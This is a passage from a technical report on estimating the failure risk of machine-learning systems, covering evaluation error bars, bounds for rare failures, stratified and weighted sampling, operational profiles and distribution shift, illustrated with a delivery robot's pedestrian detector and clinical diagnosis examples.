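A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. The fresh-noise formula still applies when the randomness is in the model rather than the input, with questions as inputs and repeated answers as draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of a single answer's score, and differences between repeated answers to the same question contribute 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

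Switching off the model's randomness instead does not reduce the error in Miller's example. A model that always gives its more likely answer to a true-or-false question is certain to be right if its probability of a correct answer was above one half, and certain to be wrong if it was below. The variance between questions triples to 1/4, the same as the variance of a single random answer before the change, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the error. The company would also be testing a model that behaves differently from the one it plans to use.

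Repetition helps most in comparisons between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when both models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, a difference has to reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if each model answers each question once and the questions are not matched between models. With matched questions and scores averaged over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough for typical pairs.

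Whether the choice of questions counts as error depends on what the score is for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, so its error does not include $V_x/n_x$. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and its confidence intervals are wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Deployment risk concerns inputs the model has not yet received, so its error includes $V_x/n_x$.

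### Few failures, or none

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes the average follows a bell curve. This method works badly for rare failures. If a detector misses a person in 3 of 1,000 independent frames, the interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, even though a miss rate can't be negative. If the detector misses nobody, the interval has zero width.

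For losses of 0 or 1, the Clopper-Pearson exact binomial interval avoids this. It contains every failure rate at which the probability of at least as many failures as observed and the probability of at most as many are both at least 2.5%. For 3 failures in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several methods on simulated test results. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They found the exact interval too wide and preferred Wilson's interval, an approximation that stays accurate in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. Their main simulations drew accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a usable pedestrian detector has a miss rate near zero. In the example above,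 Wilson's interval has almost the same upper end, 0.88%. For a decision on release, the exact interval's guarantee of at least 95% coverage at every failure rate justifies its slightly greater width.

When n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate has a simple upper bound. A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a bound of about 3/n. For example, a thousand frames without a miss rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 frames without a miss, or about 47,000 if it allows for one miss. This kind of testing is impractical for very low limits, so engineers have developed special sampling methods for rare failures.

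Drug regulators have long used the same bound for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that the bound can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. This is because the bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, which is high when the trial is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the methods of detection were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Similarly, a company will count zero misses if its labellers overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians as its detector.

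When a miss has a loss of 50 and a false alarm a loss of 1, one can bound the two error rates separately, each at 97.5% confidence, then multiply each bound by its loss and add the results. The exact interval and the 3/n bound don't apply directly to the combined loss. Because the loss for a miss is so high, a tight bound takes many frames. Even after 10,000 independent frames without a miss, the bound on the loss from misses alone is about 0.018 per frame, more than a tenth of detector A's average loss on clear days.

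### Choosing how many frames to test in each scenario

Instead of sampling all frames together, developers can fix the number $n_i$ for each scenario and combine the results with the scenario weights $\alpha_i$. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the loss within scenario i, the estimate has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

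The total variance is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $\alpha_i\sigma_i$, so a scenario deserves more frames if it is common or if its losses vary a lot. In the fairly dry town of the earlier example, 90% of frames are clear, 9% show rain and 1% fog, with miss rates of 0.2%, 1% and 10%. The company can divide 10,000 independent test frames in several ways:

| Frames tested (clear, rain, fog) | Standard error, dry town | Standard error, foggy coast | Standard error, fog alone |
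|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000, 900, 100 | 0.060 points | 0.158 points | 3.0 points |
| 7,710, 1,715, 575 | 0.052 points | 0.079 points | 1.3 points |
| 3,334, 3,333, 3,333 | 0.072 points | 0.073 points | 0.5 points |

The division in the second row is the best for the dry town, but it is only slightly better than a proportional sample. An equal split is a little worse there, but it gives a much better estimate for fog and loses little accuracy when the robot moves to the coastal town, where 5% of frames are foggy. A company that wants to reuse its stored losses for places it hasn't chosen yet should test rare scenarios far more often than they occur.

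### Frames from the same video

All these figures assume independent frames. Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 100 videos of 100 frames each, and the correlation ρ between the losses of two frames from one video is 0.3. The variance of the average then grows by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of frames per video. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 10,000 frames are worth about 326 independent ones, and the true standard error is 5.5 times the naive one. Filming each street for longer would hardly help. With 1,000 frames from each of the same 100 videos, the total would be worth 333.

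Developers don't need to know ρ to correct the standard error after the test. They can add up the deviations from the average within each video before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(L_i - \bar L)\Big)^2.$$

Here c runs over the videos and $\bar L$ is the average loss. If the losses in a video tend to be high together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller recommends this clustered standard error for benchmarks that ask several questions about one text. It was 3.05 times the naive figure on the reading test DROP, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, also a reading test. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, uses the clustered standard error where several tasks share a context. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends the approach to the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms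 and is not a simple average.

The correction needs a good number of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on families of school mathematics problems, where each family shared a template but varied the names and numbers. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the families had only 51% coverage. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Widening the ordinary interval with a ρ estimated from separate earlier results gave 93% to 98% coverage on samples concentrated in a few templates.

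In the extreme case, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software repository. Intervals from resampling repositories then never contained the true score, because resampling one repository shows no variation between repositories. Likewise, footage from a single town contains no information about how much towns differ. That information has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the company's tests of an earlier detector in several towns. In Qiu's programming benchmark, the results of ten other systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

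The textbook design effect also does not account for how many sources exist. For the mathematics problems, it predicted that the spread with ten templates would be 2.77 times the spread with one problem per template, but the measured ratio on separate templates was 3.52. The sample with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates, so it varied less from draw to draw than a sample from an unlimited supply would. Including this effect raised the prediction to 3.49. Correlation within a group is not always a reason to collect more groups. Videos filmed in fog have high losses together, but a company that fixes the share of fog by stratifying has already accounted for that part of the correlation, so it should estimate ρ within each kind of weather.

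*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a package that selects an interval method based on the data type, sample size and design. The developers still have to record which frames belong together.

### Using a sample from one place for another

A company can often reuse a test sample even if its inputs occur at the wrong rates. Let q(x) be the probability of input x in the sample's distribution, p(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) its expected loss. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

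$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(X)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[w(X)\,\ell(X)],$$

where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The average loss in use is therefore the average weighted loss in the sample. The same identity works for noise, so a team that tested all fog densities equally often can reweight them to match a real coast. Weighting by scenario is the special case in which all inputs within a scenario have the same weight.

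The identity requires q(x) to be above zero for every input that can cause a loss in use. If the sample could not have included night-time frames, weighting cannot account for them. Qiu's single-repository samples have this problem, because nine of the twelve repositories had fewer than 40 tasks and could never be chosen. Even if every kind of input can be sampled, wrong proportions bias an unweighted average. Drawing repositories with equal probability, whatever their size, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points. The identity also requires the loss for a given input to be the same under both distributions. Here the weights are exact because both distributions are known, but under a real shift developers usually have to estimate them.

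Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. If n independent losses all have the variance σ², their weighted average has the variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

losses would have the same variance, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is called the effective sample size. Suppose a sample of 1,000 frames contains 990 clear ones and 10 with fog, matching a town where 1% of frames are foggy. In a harbour where half the frames are foggy, a clear frame gets the weight 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and a foggy one 0.5/0.01 = 50. The effective sample size is 1,000²/25,253, or about 40.

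In a town with 5% fog, the weights are 0.96 and 5, and the effective sample size is 861. That figure is too high because its formula assumes that the loss has the same variance in all weather. With miss rates of 0.2% in clear weather and 10% in fog, the risk is 0.69% and the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, about the same as with 280 frames drawn directly from that town. Nearly all of the error comes from the ten foggy frames. A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but the sample can still have too few of the inputs that cause failures when the effective sample size is high.

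### Sampling error and wrong assumptions

A standard error describes how much the estimate would change if the developers drew another sample in the same way. It contains nothing about whether the distributions they drew from are the right ones. The total error is the sum of the two:

$$\hat\rho - \rho = (\hat\rho - \rho_{\text{assumed}}) + (\rho_{\text{assumed}} - \rho).$$

Here ρ is the true risk in use, and $\rho_{\text{assumed}}$ is the risk the robot would have if the assumed distributions were correct. The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second bracket doesn't depend on the sample size.

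In the dry town, the assumed risk was 0.37%. Suppose the detector misses people in 20% of frames with real fog, and the 10% estimate came from artificial fog that was too thin. The true risk is then 0.47%. With 10,000 independent frames, the 95% interval is roughly 0.25% to 0.49%, which happens to include the true risk. With a million frames, the interval narrows to 0.36% to 0.38% and excludes the true risk, so the larger test makes the company more confident in a wrong estimate. The result is almost the same if the artificial fog was realistic but 2% of frames are foggy instead of 1%.

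It makes sense to recalculate the risk under several plausible assumptions and to report that range next to the confidence interval. If fog could make up between 0.5% and 3% of frames, with the share of clear weather adjusted to match, the risk lies between 0.32% and 0.57% before accounting for sampling error. That range is about as wide as the confidence interval from 10,000 frames, so the next month's budget may be better spent on weather records and a few hundred frames of real fog than on another 100,000 simulated frames. Few evaluations report even the sampling uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed studies of fairness in hiring and found that 21 of 28 results had no measure of variability. It also found no standard for reporting uncertainty that stems from limited knowledge.

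## How often each kind of input occurs in use

This report has so far used invented weights for clear weather, rain and fog. Software engineers call a complete set of weights for the different kinds of input an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a program will receive in a stated use. John Musa explained the idea in a 1993 article on software reliability engineering. Engineers in that field define reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment.

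The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A long list of pictures that fool a detector is also a poor guide to risk unless we know how often such pictures occur in use.

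### Permitted conditions and their frequencies

An operational design domain, a term from automated driving, describes the conditions under which a system should work properly. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) wants developers to write such descriptions for AI systems in general, because a model without stated limits has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks.

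The delivery robot's domain might be "pavements in daylight, in clear weather, rain or fog". This description doesn't include how often each kind of weather occurs, so it covers both the dry town and the foggy coast, although the detector's miss rate is about twice as high on the coast.

A company can enforce a domain, for example by calling the robot in when visibility drops, but it can only estimate a profile. Changing the domain also changes the profile. If the company stops the robot from operating in fog, all the remaining frames show clear weather or rain, and the miss rate falls to 0.27% in the dry town and 0.28% on the coast. This removes nearly all of the difference in miss rate between the two towns, so the company no longer needs to know precisely how foggy each one is, though it does need a reliable way to recognise fog.

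### How far the mix moves the risk

The detector's miss rate is 10% in fog and 0.2% in clear weather, so moving one percentage point of frames from clear weather to fog adds 1% of the difference, or about 0.098 points, to the risk. Moving four points raises the risk from 0.37% to 0.76%. Moving the same four points to rain would add only 0.03 points, because the detector does almost as well in rain as in clear weather. The effect of an error in the profile is therefore proportional to the difference in failure rates, and a company with little time to study weather records should use it to estimate how often fog occurs.

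Language models can show large differences of this kind. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks resemble the easier test 80% of the time and the harder one 20% of the time would get 83.8% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, the user would get 62.3%, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row, if the tasks are independent, would fall from 17% to 0.9%. These mixes, like those in the original evaluation, are only illustrative. Nobody had measured how often real users bring each kind of task.

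### Dividing the input space into cells

Clear, rain and fog are coarse categories that someone chose by hand. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, instead divided the whole space of possible inputs into small cells and calculated

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the probability of an error on the next input. This formula is the earlier sum over scenarios, with a loss of 0 or 1 and much smaller scenarios.

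Their main example is a set of points in a square with sides of length 1, where each point belongs to one of two classes. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. Recorded points with different labels were never closer together than about 0.004, so the team cut the square into 250 × 250 cells of that width and assumed that each cell has a single correct label.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth hill over every recorded point and adds the hills up. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates its probability.
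3. Find the correct label of each cell. If it contains recorded points, use their label. If it is empty, use the label that the model itself gives most often to random points in the cell. If it contains points with different labels, count every answer there as wrong.
4. Draw random points evenly from each remaining cell and record the share that the model misclassifies.
5. Multiply each cell's probability by its failure rate and add the products.

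The plain average of the failure rates was 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, because the recorded points were densest near the boundary between the classes, where the model made most of its errors.

The error on the ordinary test set was much higher, at 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's robustness against small changes. However, if the test points follow the profile, as the method assumes, the test error and the weighted sum estimate the same probability, so at least one of them is inaccurate. The rule for empty cells is a likely cause. If the model gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, that label wins the vote and the cell counts as having no failures. Zhao and colleagues concede that the rule is a strong assumption wherever the model does worse than guessing.

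The paper's 97.5% upper bound is also below the test error. The paper prints the bound as 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Putting the printed variance into the paper's formula gives about 0.9%, which is still only half the test error.

### Too many cells for a photograph

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A square has two dimensions, but an MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784, one for each pixel. Just splitting each pixel's brightness range in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits.

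Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. They estimated the profile over these lists, which have 8 numbers for each digit and 16 for each CIFAR-10 photograph. Compression made the profile easier to estimate, but they still had to test small changes to the actual pixels. They ran these tests only for the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At the reported times per cell, that takes about 20 hours of computing for the digits and 43 for the photographs.

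For the digits, the unweighted average failure rate was 10.7% and the weighted average was 3.7%, so the model did better on common kinds of digit than on unusual ones. For the photographs, the two averages were almost equal, at 23.8% and 23.4%.

The untested cells still need a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing until the tested cells cover, for example, 99% of the probability, and then either treating the model as always wrong in the rest or giving them an average rate. If the model counts as always wrong in the remaining 1%, the estimate can't fall below 1%, which is more than twice the robot's risk in the dry town. An average rate is too low when rare inputs are harder than common ones, as fog is in the robot example.

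*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a longer version of the work by Dong, Huang and colleagues, randomly samples small regions around recorded pictures instead of ranking cells by probability. It then averages the regions' failure rates, using weights from the profile. Rare pictures can be selected this way, but only if they are already in the collection. On the digits, a few large weights made the variance fluctuate and the upper bound loose, much as the few foggy frames did in the reweighted harbour sample.

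Dong and colleagues also point out that most empty cells will never be filled, because they correspond to no plausible picture. The method does not distinguish these from cells that are empty only because their inputs are rare, and the missing risk would be in those rare-input cells.

For photographs, then, hand-chosen scenarios remain the practical option. As with the cell method, estimating a profile requires no correct labels for the model's task. The robot company can count foggy frames in ordinary footage from service without anyone marking the pedestrians. It should not take the shares from its training data, because developers often balance that data on purpose.

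### When the profile is uncertain

A company with only a few weeks of records has to combine them with some initial belief about the weather. In Bayesian statistics, that belief is a probability distribution called a prior, and with little data the choice of prior can decide the result. Imprecise probability methods use a whole set of priors and report the range of answers. For the share of one category in a profile, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give the range as

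$$\frac{m}{M+s} \;\le\; \text{expected share} \;\le\; \frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

where M is the number of recorded inputs, m the number in the category, and s the weight of the prior, expressed as a number of imaginary observations.

Suppose the robot company has 50 frames from widely separated times, none of them foggy, and sets s to 2. The expected share of fog lies between 0 and 3.8%. If rain stays at 9%, the risk lies between 0.27% and 0.65%. Only the two ends of the fog range need checking, because the risk is a weighted sum. With 5,000 such frames, 50 of them foggy, the range for fog shrinks to 1.00% to 1.04%.

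This range is narrower than a confidence interval because it reflects only the choice of prior and not sampling error, so a company that reports only this range would understate its uncertainty. Even after 50 independent frames without fog, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 6% for the fog share, and at that share the risk would be 0.86%.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to the failure rates of language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in Python influence the estimate for C++, but results in law don't. The operational profile supplies the weights at each level. HIP-LLM gives a range for the failure probability, or for the probability of completing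 a given number of future tasks without failure. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover long conversations or agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to a system in which three language models read an official web page about a chemical and vote on which hazard statements it lists. They assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one statement and 80% concern substances with several. They estimated that the voting system's failure probability was 3.6% to 6.2%. Letting the 20% share vary between 5% and 35% widened the range to 2.9% to 6.7%. Uncertainty about the models therefore contributed more to the final range than uncertainty about the mix of requests, though the 5% to 35% range was only illustrative.

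The evidence about the models was thin. The team tested each model ten times on each of nine substances and treated the repeated runs as independent. When they counted each substance once, the range became 4.8% to 41%. Borrowing data between groups also visibly affected the upper limits. GPT-5-mini and a small Qwen model each had no failures in 20 runs on substances with one statement, but their upper limits for those substances were 7.6% and 13.7%. The Qwen model's limit was higher because it had failed in 30 of 70 runs on the other substances. This is reasonable if the two groups are alike, but a reader who saw only the limits might not realize that they depend on that assumption.

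### One model, different users

Zhao, first author of the cell method paper, argues that a language model's reliability can be defined only for specified users and conditions of use. Two people can run the same program and encounter its faults at very different rates. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, one may accept a refusal to answer, while the other finds it useless.

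Zhao illustrates a usable claim with a billing assistant. The company accepts a fixed version of the service only if, for its own customers, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. If the estimate were 1.8% and the upper bound 2.9%, the company would have to reject that version or test it further. The figures are hypothetical, and Zhao presents the framework as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated.

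The claim follows almost directly from the definition of reliability, so its practical importance depends on how much failure rates differ between tasks. If one model has a lower failure rate than another on every kind of input, all users who agree on what a failure is can choose it without needing a profile. Choosing between the robot's detectors A and B does require a profile, because A is better only in clear weather. In a town without rain, A would be the better choice unless fog appeared in more than about 12% of frames.

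Usage logs are the obvious source for a language model's profile, and replaying real conversations avoids the need to write the profile down. But logs have gaps. Zhao mentions privacy limits, small groups of users with few records, and feedback that only some users give. People may also stop bringing a model the tasks it handles badly, in which case a log from an old model would contain too few of the tasks that users will try on its successor.

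### From risk per input to harm per year

The harm that a system causes also depends on its exposure, meaning how much people use it. If N is the number of occasions for failure in a year, p the probability of failure on each, h the probability that a failure leads to harm, and S the average severity of that harm, then

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N\,p\,h\,S.$$

A failure must be able to cause harm on each occasion counted. For the robot, an encounter with a person in its path is therefore a better unit than a single camera frame, because missing the person in one frame does no harm if the robot detects them in the next and stops.

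Suppose a robot has 60,000 such encounters a year and fails to stop only if the detector misses the person in five successive frames. The detector misses 5% of people in single frames. If these misses were independent, the detector would miss the person in all five frames in about 3 encounters out of 10 million, or about once every 50 years. If it missed the same people in every frame, for example because they wore dark clothing, the robot would fail to stop in 5% of encounters, or 3,000 times a year. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so the company has to test whole encounters.

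If such tests show a failure in 1 of 20,000 encounters, the company should expect three failures per robot per year. If a third of those end in a collision, that is one collision per robot per year, or fifty for a fleet of fifty. These expected numbers hold even if the encounters are not independent. Independence does affect the chance of a year without a collision, which would be about 37% for one robot if the encounters were independent. Total harm can rise even when the detector becomes safer. For example, if the company halves the failure rate and then triples the fleet, it should expect 50% more collisions.

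### The objection that software does not fail at random

Khlaaf objects to extending the use of failure rates from hardware to software. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component breaks down because causes such as radiation strike at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, says their causes can be removed only by changing the design or a similar factor. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems that cause software to fail. She thinks machine learning models have the same limitations and more.

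The standard reply, which Zhao restates, is that the failures are systematic, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which of them will trigger a failure. If a fixed program without internal randomness fails on an input, it will fail every time it receives that input in the same state. In the formula for risk, the program f is fixed and only the inputs are random. Their probabilities are the operational profile. Likewise, the detector's 10% miss rate in fog is the share of foggy frames that it always gets wrong.

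Defining software's failure probability over the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use, answers the objection that such a probability is meaningless. The probability then depends entirely on the profile. This is a problem when attackers supply the inputs, because they can change them in response to the system's defences and need not follow any fixed distribution.

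Khlaaf's point about design problems also holds, because a miss rate of 0.37% doesn't explain why the detector misses people. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Testing for faults favours difficult and suspicious inputs, while estimating reliability requires inputs in realistic proportions or weights that correct for unrealistic ones. A developer needs both kinds of testing. Repairing a fault creates a new version, and the old reliability estimate may not apply to it.

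Systematic failures matter most when engineers add backups. Two sensors that each independently fail 5% of the time would fail together in 0.25% of cases. Two copies of the same detector using the same camera miss the same people, so they still fail together 5% of the time. Different models may fail together less often, but how much less often is hard to establish. In the chemical study, if the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have been expected to fail together in about three runs on substances with several hazard statements, but they did so in none. Tunctürk and colleagues call this weak evidence because the failures came from only a few substances.

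The reply also does not cover harm from a system that works as specified. Khlaaf defines safety as the absence of harm to others, including harm that follows from the system's intended behaviour. A robot that correctly stops for every pedestrian may block a narrow pavement and force a wheelchair user into the road. Checking its pedestrian detector against the correct labels would reveal no failure, and the harm would count towards the risk only if the loss included it.

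## Estimating risk when the inputs change and labels are missing

An operational profile describes the inputs a model will receive, but calculating the loss on them also requires correct labels, which often arrive late or never once the model is in use. A bank finds out months after granting a loan whether the borrower defaults, and a hospital may never find out whether a patient it sent home had pneumonia. Without these labels, developers have to estimate the current risk from older labelled data and the unlabelled inputs the model now receives.

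### Three kinds of shift

What they can infer depends on what has changed. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every pair of input and label, and there are two ways to split it:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Here p(y | x) is the probability of label y for a given input x, and p(x | y) is the probability of input x among the cases with label y.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). For example, family doctors may start sending older patients to a hospital, while a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have pneumonia as before.

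Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which many more people have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. Suppose a model predicts which pneumonia patients will die, and a new antibiotic saves those with bacterial infections. The same test results then indicate a lower risk of death than before. Label shift can also change p(y | x). For example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes that are neither covariate shift nor label shift.

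The direction of cause and effect can help in choosing whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. Covariate shift suits models that predict effects from causes, such as lung disease from smoking habits, while label shift suits models that infer causes from effects, such as a disease from an X-ray. Both shifts can occur together. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses shifts in which the ratio of new to old probability is a function of x multiplied by a function of y. Every such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, but unlabelled inputs alone do not determine how much of each has occurred.

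### The same inputs with different risks

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient who coughs and in nobody else. Last year, 180 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had a cough. Of those, 90 had pneumonia, as did 10 of the other 820. This year, half of the patients have a cough. There may be a pneumonia outbreak, which is a label shift, or family doctors may be referring more of their coughing patients, which is a covariate shift.

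| Per 1,000 patients | Last year | Outbreak | More referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 180 | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms | 90 | 50 | 250 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 25.6% |
| Average loss if a miss counts 50 and a false alarm 1 | 0.59 | 2.55 | 0.55 |

The model receives the same inputs in both cases, but its error rate is two and a half times as high with more referrals as in the outbreak. If a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, however, the outbreak is far worse. Any method that uses only last year's records and this year's unlabelled inputs will give the same estimate for both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

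*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that extra unlabelled inputs, such as records of whether more patients cough, improve the estimate of the input distribution but contain no information about which of the possible labelling rules produced the data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data unless the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine p(y | x) for that data. With no assumptions, the error rate in the example could be anything from 0%, if everyone with a cough and nobody else has pneumonia, to 100%, if everyone without a cough and nobody else has it.

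A few labels can distinguish an outbreak from a change in referrals. If the clinic tests ten randomly chosen patients with a cough, it should expect nine to have pneumonia in an outbreak and five if referrals have changed. The chance of finding at least eight cases is 93% in an outbreak and about 5% otherwise.

### Weighting old cases by a density ratio

Under covariate shift, the expected loss for a given input stays the same, so importance weights can correct an average of old losses. Developers don't know the two distributions, so they have to estimate each weight, which is also called a density ratio. One common way is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it assigns input x the probability g(x) of being new, the weight is

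$$w(x) = \frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}},$$

where the second factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples.

Suppose a diagnostic model has 2,000 labelled cases from one hospital and 1,000 unlabelled cases from another:

| Age | Old cases | New cases | Error rate on old cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1,600 | 300 | 5% | 0.375 |
| 65 and over | 400 | 700 | 15% | 3.5 |

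Of the 1,100 older patients, 700 come from the new hospital, so g is 0.636 and g/(1 − g) is 1.75. Multiplying by 2,000/1,000 gives the weight of 3.5. The estimated error rate at the new hospital is (1,600 × 0.375 × 5% + 400 × 3.5 × 15%)/2,000 = 12%, compared with 7% at the old one. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size from 2,000 to about 780.

This estimate is wrong if older patients at the new hospital have complications that the records don't show. It also doesn't cover kinds of patient that the old hospital never treated. With dozens of features instead of one, the second classifier may separate the hospitals almost perfectly, and the weights then become unstable. For example, raising g from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the weight about ten times larger. In the cough example, this method estimates an error rate of 25.6% whatever the cause, although the true rate in an outbreak is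 10%.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the whole ratio. They choose weights that stay as equal as possible while making the old data match the new data on selected statistics. The solution is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j))},$$

where Φ(xᵢ) lists the statistics for case i and ξ holds one fitted coefficient for each. If the only statistic is the share of patients over 65, the weights are proportional to those in the table. Matching too little can mislead, though. Two groups of patients can have the same average temperature even if one group is healthy and the other is split between fever and hypothermia. The team therefore sorts every feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten bins and matches the share of cases in each bin.

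The tests covered 292 covariate shifts, made by splitting tables of income, credit and health data on one feature at a time. The true error was the average distance between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label. The shifts were grouped by how much they changed this error. Across the groups, the method's estimates were off by 0.007 to 0.014 on average, compared with 0.015 to 0.028 for estimates that used weights from a second classifier.

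The difference was larger under sparse joint shift, in which a few features and the label change together while the distribution of the remaining features given these stays the same. To create this shift, the researchers also raised the share of positive labels from 20% in the old data to 50% in the new. In the group where the model's error rose most, by 0.27 to 0.34, classifier weighting misestimated the new error by 0.249, nearly as much as the rise itself, while entropic projection was off by 0.064. The theory behind entropic projection guarantees an accurate estimate only if the matched statistics are rich enough and one model could do well on both the old and the new data. Checking the second condition requires labels from the new data.

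### When doctors decide which labels exist

Even the old hospital may lack many labels, because a result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose it tested 1,200 of the 1,600 younger patients but only 100 of the 400 older ones. The error rate among tested patients is 5.8%, which underestimates even the old hospital's error rate. If doctors chose whom to test at random within each age group, each tested older patient represents four older patients. Multiplying by the earlier weight of 3.5 gives each of them a weight of 14. The same calculation gives each tested younger patient a weight of 0.5, and the weighted error rate for the new hospital is again 12%.

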